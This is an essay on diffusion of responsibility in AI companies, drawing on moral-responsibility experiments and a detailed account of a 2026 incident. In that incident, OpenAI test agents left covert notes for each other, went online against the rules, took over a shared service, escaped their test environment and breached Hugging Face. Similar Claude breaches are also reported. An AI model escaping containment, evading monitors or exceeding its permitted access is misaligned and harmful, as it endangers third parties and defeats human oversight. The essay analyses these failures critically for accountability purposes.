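Bystanders only fail to help, but the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech studied people who could earn money by doing harm. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2017) describes an experiment with 252 participants, mostly students, in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a mouse killed, or receive nothing and save it. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each member who agreed to the killing received €10, whatever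 the others did, and a single agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. The members chose at the same time and couldn't communicate.

Before choosing, every participant watched a video of mice dying in gas, to make the choice clear. The mice were healthy surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, though participants learned this only afterwards.

When deciding alone, 46.0 per cent of participants agreed to the killing of mice, compared with 58.6 per cent in groups. All the mice in the group condition died because every group contained at least one person who agreed. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) give the same rates of agreement in a later manuscript with the same title, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2020.

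The difference of 12.6 percentage points is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). If the true difference is that large, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time. The result therefore needed a replication, which Falk and Szech carried out.

Their explanation is that people in groups thought their own choice was unlikely to matter. A member who refuses saves the eight mice only if all seven others refuse too. If each of the others agrees with probability 0.2, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so her refusal saves 8 × 0.21, or about 1.7 mice on average, compared with one if she were choosing alone. If each agrees with probability 0.5, the chance falls to 0.5⁷, which is less than 1 per cent, and her refusal saves only about 0.06 of a mouse on average. Refusing saves the same average number in a group as alone when each of the others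 agrees with a probability of about 0.26. So a person who cares only about results has more reason to be careful in a group than alone if she expects her colleagues to behave well, and less if she expects them to behave badly.

In Falk and Szech's model, such a person takes the money if

*u* > *p* × *c*

where *u* is the value to her of €10, *p* is the chance she gives to being pivotal, and *c* is how bad it would be, in her eyes, to cause the deaths. Some people have such weak objections that they would agree even if they were deciding alone. Their presence lowers *p* for everyone else, so people with slightly stronger objections agree as well, which lowers *p* again. A group can unravel in this way even if most of its members would have refused alone.

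Participants' beliefs about their groups fit this account. Falk and Szech asked them how many of the other seven had agreed to the killing. Of the 17 who answered "none", only one had agreed to it. But the question came after the choice, and people who have just refused may assume that others did too. Falk and colleagues also had 87 outsiders estimate the chance of being pivotal in the replication, and their average estimate was close to the participants'. This makes it less likely that participants invented convenient beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs caused the choices.

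About 18 per cent of the group members who thought their refusal could not change the outcome still refused, giving up €10 to avoid taking part. Kutz, who holds participants accountable whether or not they make a difference, would say that they had understood their position correctly.

Falk and Szech conclude that an organisation that wants its members to behave morally should assign responsibility to them individually. That goes further than their experiment supports. They varied how much each person's choice mattered, but didn't tell anyone that she was responsible, alone or with others. Nobody faced a penalty or had to explain her choice, and payments came in sealed envelopes so that even the staff handing them over didn't know who had earned what. The experiment is better evidence for their narrower advice to avoid rules that let a group make an immoral choice when only its least moral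 member supports it. An AI company would have such a rule if any one of eight teams could deploy a model without the others' agreement.

Organisations can make the same excuse about each other. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in the Enron fraud, as saying that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, though he added that this was no excuse. An AI company that releases a risky model because its rivals would release one anyway is reasoning as Fastow did, and its rivals can make the same argument about it.

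### A donation that anyone could destroy

The replication replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. A participant deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. In a group of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight gave up their €10, and nothing if anyone kept it. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of the 120 who decided in groups. None of the 15 groups made a donation. This difference between individuals and groups is larger than in the mouse experiment, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger (*p* = 0.004).

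Falk and Szech then surprised the participants with a second round. Behaviour hardly changed among those who decided alone, but in the groups, whose members had learned that the donation had failed, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Before that, group members had greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, which was about 0.2 per cent given how many people were donating. This false optimism had stopped some of them from keeping the money. Employees of an AI company who hold back a few times and see that it changes nothing might similarly stop holding back.

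Another 240 people decided in order, each seeing what the earlier members of their group had done. Overall, 72.1 per cent kept the money, and only two of the 30 groups made a donation. Once one member had kept the money and so destroyed the group's donation, about 95 per cent of those who followed kept their €10 too. While the donation was intact, only 32 per cent (28 of 87) kept the money, a lower rate than among people who decided alone. Falk and Szech suggest that when everyone so far has chosen to donate, the next person is more likely to decide the outcome and can also see that the group behaves well.

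The committee and the chief executive in the release example also acted late in a sequence. They didn't know about the shortened test, so as far as they could tell, everyone before them had done their job. In the charity experiment, this made people more careful. But being careful there meant giving up €10, and each person knew exactly what was at stake. In a company, being careful often means checking whether there is a problem, and an apparently perfect record may make people less inclined to check.

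Other researchers have looked for the same effect and not found it. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes an experiment by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir in which people decided whether to donate towards surgery for leprosy patients in India. Participants in groups were no less likely to give, and Bartling and Özdemir suggest that the excuse may fail where social norms are very strong. In an interview with Prolific, which recruits research participants, Kajsa Hansson described experiments in which groups of five voted on how much money to take. The groups behaved no worse than people who decided alone, and members who thought their own vote less likely to be decisive were no more selfish. In a vote, unlike in the mouse experiment, one selfish member usually can't impose the result on everyone else. Most company committees are more like Hansson's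 groups in this respect.

### When one careful person is enough

In the release example, one question from any committee member would have been enough. The mouse experiment had the opposite rule, since one bad choice was enough to do the harm. Reporting a problem is often like the release example, because only one person needs to give the warning.

Campos-Mercade tested this kind of case with 378 people. A recipient started with nothing, and one, two or three other people started with €10 each. Any of them could pay €3 to make sure the recipient got €5, and a second payment added nothing. Over all rounds, people paid 56 per cent of the time when only one person could pay, 43 per cent when two could and 36 per cent when three could. Each person paid less often in a larger group, but the recipient was still better off. If people choose independently at these rates, the chance that at least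 one pays rises from 56 per cent with one person to 68 per cent with two and 74 per cent with three.

Generous people paid less often in a group when they knew that most of the others were generous too. Campos-Mercade sorted participants by whether they had paid when deciding alone, then told them how many of the six people in their new pool had paid. When deciding alone again, those who had paid before did so about 85 per cent of the time, whatever the pool. In groups of three, 60 per cent of them paid if few others in the pool had paid before, and 40 per cent if most had. In groups of two, the rates were 69 and 52 per cent.

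At the lower rates, a group of only generous people would help the recipient 77 per cent of the time with two members and 78 per cent with three, while one of them alone would help 85 per cent of the time. Each person is as generous in the group as alone, but relies on the others to help.

Suppose two people both think an outcome is worth twice the effort it would take either of them to bring it about. If one of them were sure that the other would act, she would leave it to him, and if she were sure that he wouldn't, she would act herself. She is indifferent only if he acts half the time. If both act half the time, neither acts in a quarter of cases, so the outcome happens in three quarters of them. A willing person who is alone always acts. One person picked at random is therefore more likely than two people to bring about the outcome if more than 75 per cent of people are willing to act,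 and less likely if fewer are. This reasoning applies only if at least half of people are willing.

Campos-Mercade found a similar pattern when he reanalysed 80 bystander studies. A group was more likely than one person to provide help in 48 of them, and less likely in 32. The lone bystander became more likely than the group to provide help when about 80 per cent of people would have helped alone.

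This suggests that an AI company should treat different teams differently. Many people join safety teams because they care about the risks, so each may reasonably expect a colleague to raise any problem. Naming the person who must check could therefore help a lot. On a team where few people would risk annoying their managers, it may matter more that several people can see the problem, since that makes it more likely that at least one of them will speak up. However, the experiment involved €3 and anonymous strangers who couldn't talk to each other. Committee members can talk, so they can avoid much of the difficulty by agreeing at the start of the meeting who will ask about the test.

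### Telling people that they share responsibility

Telling a company's staff that safety is everyone's job may change how responsible they feel and how responsible outsiders think they are, even though it doesn't change the voting rules or the penalties.

*Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, 2002) reports an experiment on how group size affects people's sense of responsibility. In groups of two, four, six or eight, 122 students answered test questions and solved a murder mystery. The researchers then told each group, at random, that it had done very well or very badly, and asked each member to divide 100 points of responsibility among everyone in the group, including themselves.

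The share of responsibility people claimed fell roughly in proportion to the size of the group. Members divided the points unequally, depending on the part each person had played, and they agreed to a significant degree about who had contributed most. Members of pairs gave more responsibility to their partners after failure than after success, but groups of four tended to accept the blame.

The fall with group size is less informative than it looks, because when people have to divide 100 points, the average share must be smaller among eight people than among two. Someone who thought every member fully responsible for the whole result, as Kutz does, couldn't have said so. Forsyth and colleagues also asked about responsibility only after the task, so their results don't show that people who claimed fewer points had worked less carefully.

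Outsiders also seem to divide responsibility among group members, at least when the group causes harm. *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions*, a research summary from the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, describes an experiment in which people chose punishments for offenders who had acted alone or in a group. They punished group members less than lone offenders for causing a death, whether on purpose or by accident, but punished both equally for attempted murder. The researchers' explanation is that people divide the causing of a harm among group members, and a failed attempt causes no harm.

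If this holds for companies, members of a large team can expect less punishment for a disaster than someone who caused it alone, which may weaken their motive to prevent it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging decision owners by their conduct instead of by outcomes. This would avoid the problem, because the training lead couldn't share the blame for hiding a cut with everyone who contributed to the harm.

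Blaming the company as a whole might also reduce the blame on its members. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2011), the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young found that the more people thought of a group as having a mind, the less they attributed minds to the individuals in it. They also held the group more responsible for its collective actions. People who see a company this way might well blame its employees less, though seeing less of a mind in someone is not the same as excusing her. French and Pettit both think that a company's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility. If most people instead treat the two as alternatives, a public campaign to hold an AI company responsible could reduce the blame on the executives who run it.

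### When everyone pays for one person's act

Pettit's argument is about penalties, and none of the participants in the mouse experiment faced one. Penalizing the whole group might not have solved the problem there, because a shared penalty can have the same weakness as the moral motive.

Suppose Falk and Szech had fined all eight members whenever the mice died. A member who agreed to the killing would cause the fine only if the other seven had refused, since otherwise she would pay it anyway. To deter someone who cared only about money, the fine would have to be more than about €48 each if each of the others agreed with probability 0.2, and more than €1,280 each if that probability were 0.5. A fine only on those who agreed would need to be just over €10 in either case.

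A shared penalty of reasonable size works only if members can see what the others are doing and influence it. Lenders to poor people have relied on this for decades. Under group liability, neighbours who borrow together must cover the debt of any member who doesn't repay. The theory is that they will then refuse to borrow with unreliable people, watch how the others use their loans and press them to pay. They have the local knowledge and social influence that the bank lacks.

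The economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested this with a bank in the Philippines in *Group versus Individual Liability* (2014). In one trial, they removed group liability from randomly chosen existing borrowing groups but kept the weekly meetings. After three years, default had not increased, and the groups had grown. In a second trial, they randomly assigned new villages to group or individual liability. Default again did not differ, but fewer groups formed under individual liability.

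The trials are evidence against the idea that borrowers are careful because they would have to pay each other's debts. But the group may still have kept people paying even without shared liability, because everyone met once a week and knew who had repaid. Borrowing also differs from AI safety because a missed payment is obvious within days, while a weak safety test may look the same as a good one for years.

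A shared penalty could also have the opposite effect from the one Pettit wants. If all seven people in the release example would lose their bonuses when a fault became public, each would have a reason to prevent the fault, but also a reason to help hide it once it had happened. A company that uses shared penalties would have to exempt anyone who reports a problem from them.

### Having to explain a decision

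People may also be more careful if they know they will have to justify themselves. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found no general rule that accountability improves judgement. People are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. They are also more likely to do so if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, is interested in accuracy, and cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result.

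Without these conditions, people tend to take shortcuts. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they often move towards that view. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments to defend what they have done.

Everyone in the release example knew that the company wanted to release the model. An evaluator who has to defend her report to managers with a release date in mind may take more care, but she could spend much of it making the warning easier to accept. She would probably think harder if she knew, before seeing the results, that she would have to explain her reasoning to reviewers whose opinion she couldn't guess. Independent reviewers inside a company might meet these conditions if they know enough about the tests and don't always reach the conclusion that management prefers.

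Nothing in this list requires that only one person be accountable. A committee could ask each member to write down her reasons before the discussion, and reviewers could question each of them. Each member would then have to defend her own reasoning, though the group would still make the decision. This also partly answers Falk and Szech, because a member would have to explain her vote even if it was unlikely to change the outcome.

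### A test for AI companies

Most participants in the diffusion experiments were students, who made decisions about mice, small sums of money or a stranger's seizure. An AI company could learn more about its own staff by hiding faults in material they review as part of their jobs. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice.

For example, the company could prepare a set of realistic evaluation reports, some of which describe a test that had stopped early. The logs attached to each report would show this to anyone who opened them. Staff would know that the set might contain planted faults, but not how many or of what kind. The company would assign them at random to one of five conditions:

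| Condition | Who reviews | What they are told | Penalty for missing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | One person | Nothing about responsibility | None |
| Group | Three people | Nothing about responsibility | None |
| Shared responsibility | Three people | All three are responsible | None |
| Shared penalty | Three people | Nothing about responsibility | All three lose part of a bonus |
| Named owner | Three people | One of them is responsible | None |

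Comparing the "alone" and "group" conditions would show the effect of acting in a group. Comparing "group" with "shared responsibility" would isolate the effect of the message, and comparing "group" with "shared penalty" would isolate the effect of the money. If reviewers open the logs less often when the company tells them they are all responsible, that would support the worry about diffusion. If they open the logs more often when they could all lose money, that would support Pettit's view.

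The researchers should record what each person does as well as whether the team catches the fault, since Darley and Latané's results show that the two can change in different directions. They should also count false alarms, because a careless team could catch every planted fault by objecting to every report.

The main obstacle would be sample size. If teams normally caught half the faults, an experiment would need about 170 independent results in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent. Each team could review many reports, but results from the same team are not independent, so one company would probably have too few safety staff. Several companies could pool their results, or include the outside evaluators they already use.

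A test like this would still miss the slower improvements in procedure that Pettit expects. To study those, companies could introduce shared penalties in some divisions before others, then compare how often staff in each group propose changes to testing procedures and how often managers adopt them.

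## Who knew and who decided in the AI incidents of 2026

Until AI companies run an experiment like that, the best evidence of how their staff respond to warnings comes from past incidents. The fullest record is of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents whose hacking skills the company was testing got out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no human directed the individual steps. But people designed the tests, received the alarms and decided to carry on, and whether any of them is to blame depends on what they knew at the time.

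### Three warnings

OpenAI describes the human decisions in its technical report of 26 August, in scattered sentences between long passages about software. The first warning came in late May, when, according to OpenAI, "an internal team" saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents in separate runs were leaving each other notes. The team also saw agents going online against the rules. OpenAI doesn't identify the team, explain whom the team told or describe any response. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI then disallowed the access. This may be a misreading, since the technical report uses "disallowed" to describe the access itself. Either way, agents were still reaching the internet in June.

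On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and saw that the agents had used a shared software service to exchange messages and get into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but in a hacking test it would be easy to mistake an agent that is breaking the rules for one that is doing well.

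A week later, the agents were using the shared service so heavily that it crashed. The responders who investigated found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the message board existed, although the responders of 27 June had known about it for eight days. The leaders also didn't realise why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

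By the time of the restart, OpenAI had most of the facts it needed, but different people held them, like the training lead and the evaluator in the release example. OpenAI doesn't explain why the June finding never reached the leaders, but it says that behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A security responder mainly wants to know whether an intruder has got in, and a researcher who would have found the messages alarming may never see a security alert.

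Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the UN panel as finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That summary omits 27 June, when responders recognised the message board and let the test continue. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* goes further, reporting that nobody realised what the agents were doing for two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fits the evidence better, reporting that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The distinction matters for blame because, unlike someone who missed a warning, someone who saw it and carried on can't plead ignorance and has to defend that decision.

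### The decision to restart

Restarting the tests on 7 July was probably the most important human decision in the case. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, dates the start of the incident to ExploitGym runs launched from that day on. If OpenAI had kept the tests off while it investigated the message board, those runs would not have happened.

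Stopping the test on 27 June might have helped less, because the agents exploited a different flaw in July. But the model that did most of the damage was in training while the earlier message board was open, and OpenAI found that this training had reinforced this kind of unauthorised communication. Stopping the training as well might have produced a better-behaved model.

OpenAI reveals less about the restart than about any other decision in the case.

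| Date in 2026 | Whom OpenAI mentions | What happened | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | "An internal team" | It saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Whom it told, and whether it could stop the work |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | They advised against stopping the test | Their reasons, and who accepted the advice |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders, and the leaders in charge of them | Responders rebuilt the service; leaders were unaware of the message board | Whether anyone had tried to tell the leaders |
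| 7 July | Nobody | Testing resumed | Who approved it, and on what evidence |
| 20 July | "OpenAI" and its responders | The company stopped the tests | Who gave the order |
| 25 July | "OpenAI" | The company stopped all training and use of the main model | Who decided |

The only judgement that OpenAI attributes to particular people is the on-call staff's advice. They were probably fairly junior, and they only advised. OpenAI writes that the tests "resumed" but does not say who restarted them. Judging a failure by its most clearly recorded acts is therefore dangerous, because a reader looking for someone to blame would find the on-call staff first.

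Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI recognised its own part in it, and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, and by the following day investigators had found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind. OpenAI then stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, told the public. Shutting down the models took longer, and staff found one leftover version still running on 29 July.

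These events suggest that people at OpenAI had the power to stop the work in June. The on-call staff would hardly have advised against stopping if it had been impossible, and the company acted within a day once it understood what had happened. The work continued in June because they did not believe a stop was necessary.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now promises to "clarify decision rights" for incidents in which its models misbehave, covering who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The wording suggests that these rights were unclear in July, and the right to approve a restart would have mattered on July 7.

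OpenAI now pages its safety, security and research staff when a severe alarm goes off, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule staff need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop. Responders may also end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is working on a back-up like the one Collins's lifeguards have, a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

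OpenAI also says that if its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Before the incident, the company had used such monitoring mainly where its staff used models for coding, and much less in research. The claim may well be true, but it isn't obvious that OpenAI lacked earlier detection, since its staff had received warnings six weeks and two weeks before the break-in. The rule about pausing would probably have made more difference than another alert.

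OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. David Robinson, a former safety employee, thinks OpenAI generally works this way, fixing problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

### What outsiders could check

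Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. It let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days in total. They studied more than 1,000 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the events of May. They did not see the technical report before its publication and did not try to confirm it.

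Accounts differ slightly on which dates the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. METR says OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. So although the on-call staff's advice fell within the period, the investigators had little evidence about it beyond what OpenAI told them.

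METR is open about the pressures on it. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text. METR says nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its findings. This openness is a good reason to trust what METR says about the agents, but it doesn't help in judging the staff, because METR was never asked to assess them.

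The UN panel's brief relies on METR's work and the two companies' disclosures, so it isn't independent evidence of who decided what. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. Monitoring and response depend heavily on people. The panel reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but doesn't recommend any.

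METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. They could take weeks or months. An investigation could answer all these questions without finding out who received the June alarm, so its terms would also have to cover the staff.

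Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. The Indian Express quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, complaining that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. California, however, can already penalise a company that fails to report a serious safety incident. Subramanyam supports two bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

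### Suppliers and contractors

OpenAI could try to pass some of the blame to its supplier JFrog, the software company that made the shared service the agents misused. The service contained flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI ran its own copy and gave many agents the same login. As METR understands it, the software wasn't explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate or to stop them from communicating through it. If so, OpenAI has to answer for relying on the service to keep its agents apart, though JFrog may have to answer for the flaws.

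The test also came from outside. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and when OpenAI investigated, it found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR says the creators didn't intend any task to be impossible, since it is hard to tell in advance whether a given weakness can be exploited. The creators could reasonably say they had disclosed the problem, but OpenAI was in a better position to see what persistent agents would do with a task they couldn't complete.

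After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it first counted three incidents and later a fourth. In these, Claude models had got online from test environments provided by an outside party and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also reported agents going rogue on a smaller scale, according to The Indian Express.

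An outside firm that provides a closed test environment should make sure that it is closed. But the AI company knows more about what its model can do, so it should also check the environment before putting the model in it. Anthropic also had the evidence in its own files, so it could hardly blame a contractor for not telling it about the incidents. There were four incidents in 141,000 records, or about one in 35,000, so it is understandable that nobody had come across them by chance. Their rarity doesn't explain why the search began only after another company's failure. Whether it should have begun earlier depends on how much work the search took and how likely such incidents seemed at the time.

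### How the four views apply to OpenAI

An individualist would ask who approved the restart. That person may have believed the responders had fixed the problem, and the rebuilt service did block some early attempts to get out. But they could have asked whether anyone had seen agents behave like this before, and anyone answering honestly would have mentioned what happened in both May and June. Thompson's standard seems to apply, because teams failing to pass on information is among the most common failures in any organisation.

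The on-call staff have a better defence. On Persson and Hedlund's account, they are responsible for the quality of their advice but not for what others did with it. If OpenAI had taught them to expect strange behaviour in hacking tests, whoever taught them would share the blame for bad advice.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the UN panel states that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" but does not say who overlooked them. Individualists would find this wording unhelpful. Thompson made the same complaint about the report on the attacks of 11 September.

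OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, but its staff had already seen the parts of that combination in May, when they watched agents pass messages and go online. This weakens OpenAI's excuse, and also the argument that AI creates a responsibility gap of its own. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but responsibility didn't require that, because they had good reason to expect that the agents would get out again.

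The case for blaming the company is stronger than the public case against any individual. OpenAI had the evidence, faced a choice with obvious risks to others and had the power to wait, so it seems to meet Pettit's conditions. On French's theory, the break-in was not OpenAI's own act, because nothing in its procedures approved it. The restart probably was OpenAI's act, if someone with the authority to do so approved it. OpenAI would then have been careless about what its agents might do. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI could still have been negligent. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

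Collins's membership duties apply most clearly to the team that noticed the activity in May. If nobody had the job of connecting strange behaviour in one run with strange behaviour in another, the team should have used its position to get OpenAI to create that job, and it may have tried. Several groups saw part of the problem, but no published evidence shows diffusion of responsibility, in which people keep quiet because they expect a colleague to act. The responders in June did investigate the alarm. If they were wrong, it was because they misjudged what they saw, and the bystander experiments do little to explain that kind of error.

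A named owner would have helped only if her job covered both the May and June warnings. The team in May was not watching the test that set off the June warning, so if each test had had its own owner, each owner might have heard about only one warning. Both warnings involved the shared service, so perhaps that service needed an owner, or one person needed to be told about every case of agents breaking out of their limits.

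OpenAI's new procedure would fail part of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, because it assigns duties to teams and not to a named person. It does better on their other demands, since outsiders could in principle check the 30-minute figure, and OpenAI has used its power to stop. Li and Schnedler might worry that three teams who share the duty to pause will each leave it to the others. But the rule requires them to pause unless they can rule out a real problem, and if they disagree, they presumably can't. Any one team could then force a pause, if it was willing to hold out against the other two.

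## What AI staff do with their share of responsibility

A rule that lets any one team force a pause works only if somebody on the team thinks the problem is theirs to raise. Interviews suggest that many developers don't think so. In 2026, however, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies publicly asked for slower development, and some of them quit.

### Someone else's job

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems to find out where they thought their responsibility ended. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men. They readily agreed that AI systems could do harm, but nearly always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

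Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, which means building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand how anyone else's part works. One engineer had built a translation system from existing components. He expected the next person in the chain to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the system had the final responsibility. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence firms was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Another participant compared himself to someone who sells a pipe-making machine to a customer who uses it to make gun barrels.

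These people don't seem to have been making excuses. The translation engineer even apologised at the start of his interview because he thought his project was too simple to be useful for ethics research. Widder and Nafus also found that developers could see harms clearly once they stepped outside their role as engineers. This is a problem for Collins's theory, which relies on people using their roles to improve what their organisation does, because the role seems to stop them from noticing harms.

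The interviews can't show how common the attitude is, and they took place before ChatGPT made AI a public concern. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November 2026, still cites them for the point that people who answer only for their own component may ignore harms elsewhere, which it treats as a general risk of modular work. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites them to support a stronger claim, that sharing responsibility within an organisation can leave nobody identifiably answerable. The interviews show where developers think their responsibility ends, but they don't establish this claim, because an investigator could still find out which engineer chose a faulty component and ask why.

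### When the company asks directly

Companies often try to correct this attitude by making staff fill in a form about possible harms. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how staff respond. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation, and interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had prepared templates and training, and coached people through them. The data scientists mostly ignored the material. One skipped the fairness sections, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

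Nahar and colleagues suspected that staff had heard so many news stories about race and gender bias that they assumed other projects were harmless. The researchers therefore used a language model to write surprising stories about harm that a participant's own system could cause. In one story, maintenance software neglects the only lift a disabled employee can use, because few people ride in it.

In a test of the stories, 29 practitioners, most with no particular commitment to responsible AI, looked for possible harms in their own projects. Each worked first without stories, then with either ordinary AI-written stories or the more striking kind.

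| Stories in the second task | Average time on first task | Average time on second task | New categories of harm found in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Striking | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

The difference is large for such a small experiment, though participants may have taken some of the new harms from the stories. Participants could also ask for extra stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five of them. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants to ask whether they had changed anything at work. Only nine replied, which is too few to show a lasting effect.

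The result still suggests that some people neglect possible harms because they can't imagine their own work causing any. If so, telling staff about near misses in their own projects may do more good than giving them another form to fill out. AI companies now have plenty of examples of such near misses.

Neither study was about safety staff at the leading AI companies, who usually took the job because they worry about the technology. They already see the risks as their concern and don't need stories to persuade them. They disagree about what to do, especially about whether to stay.

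### A petition and three resignations

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, apparently describes the same letter. It called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. This is a natural request from people who think their company can't safely slow down alone. Signing also let them object without leaving or accusing their employer of anything in particular. Kutz would say that signatories who went back to training models were still taking part in the development they wanted to slow.

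On 8 September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He posted that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", according to The Irish Times. He said in an interview that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made him more afraid that companies were losing control of their models. But he described the decision as mostly gradual and emotional, until something "snapped".

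Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he explained why on 11 September, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. He mostly blames competition, which he thinks pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and he thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He doubts that governments will find the will to slow AI down while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies, so he decided to join METR.

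David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In his resignation essay, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, he complains more about OpenAI's culture than about particular rules. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to use that kind of expertise. He also wants new science, before companies build more capable models, to ensure that those models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. According to thezvi, Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction, so a person can find a company's practices unacceptable without being especially worried that AI will kill everyone.

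### The people who stayed

Many who shared these concerns kept their jobs. The Irish Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote he was worried AI would kill everyone. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied to Robinson's essay and called its main criticism correct. He thought safety practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough.

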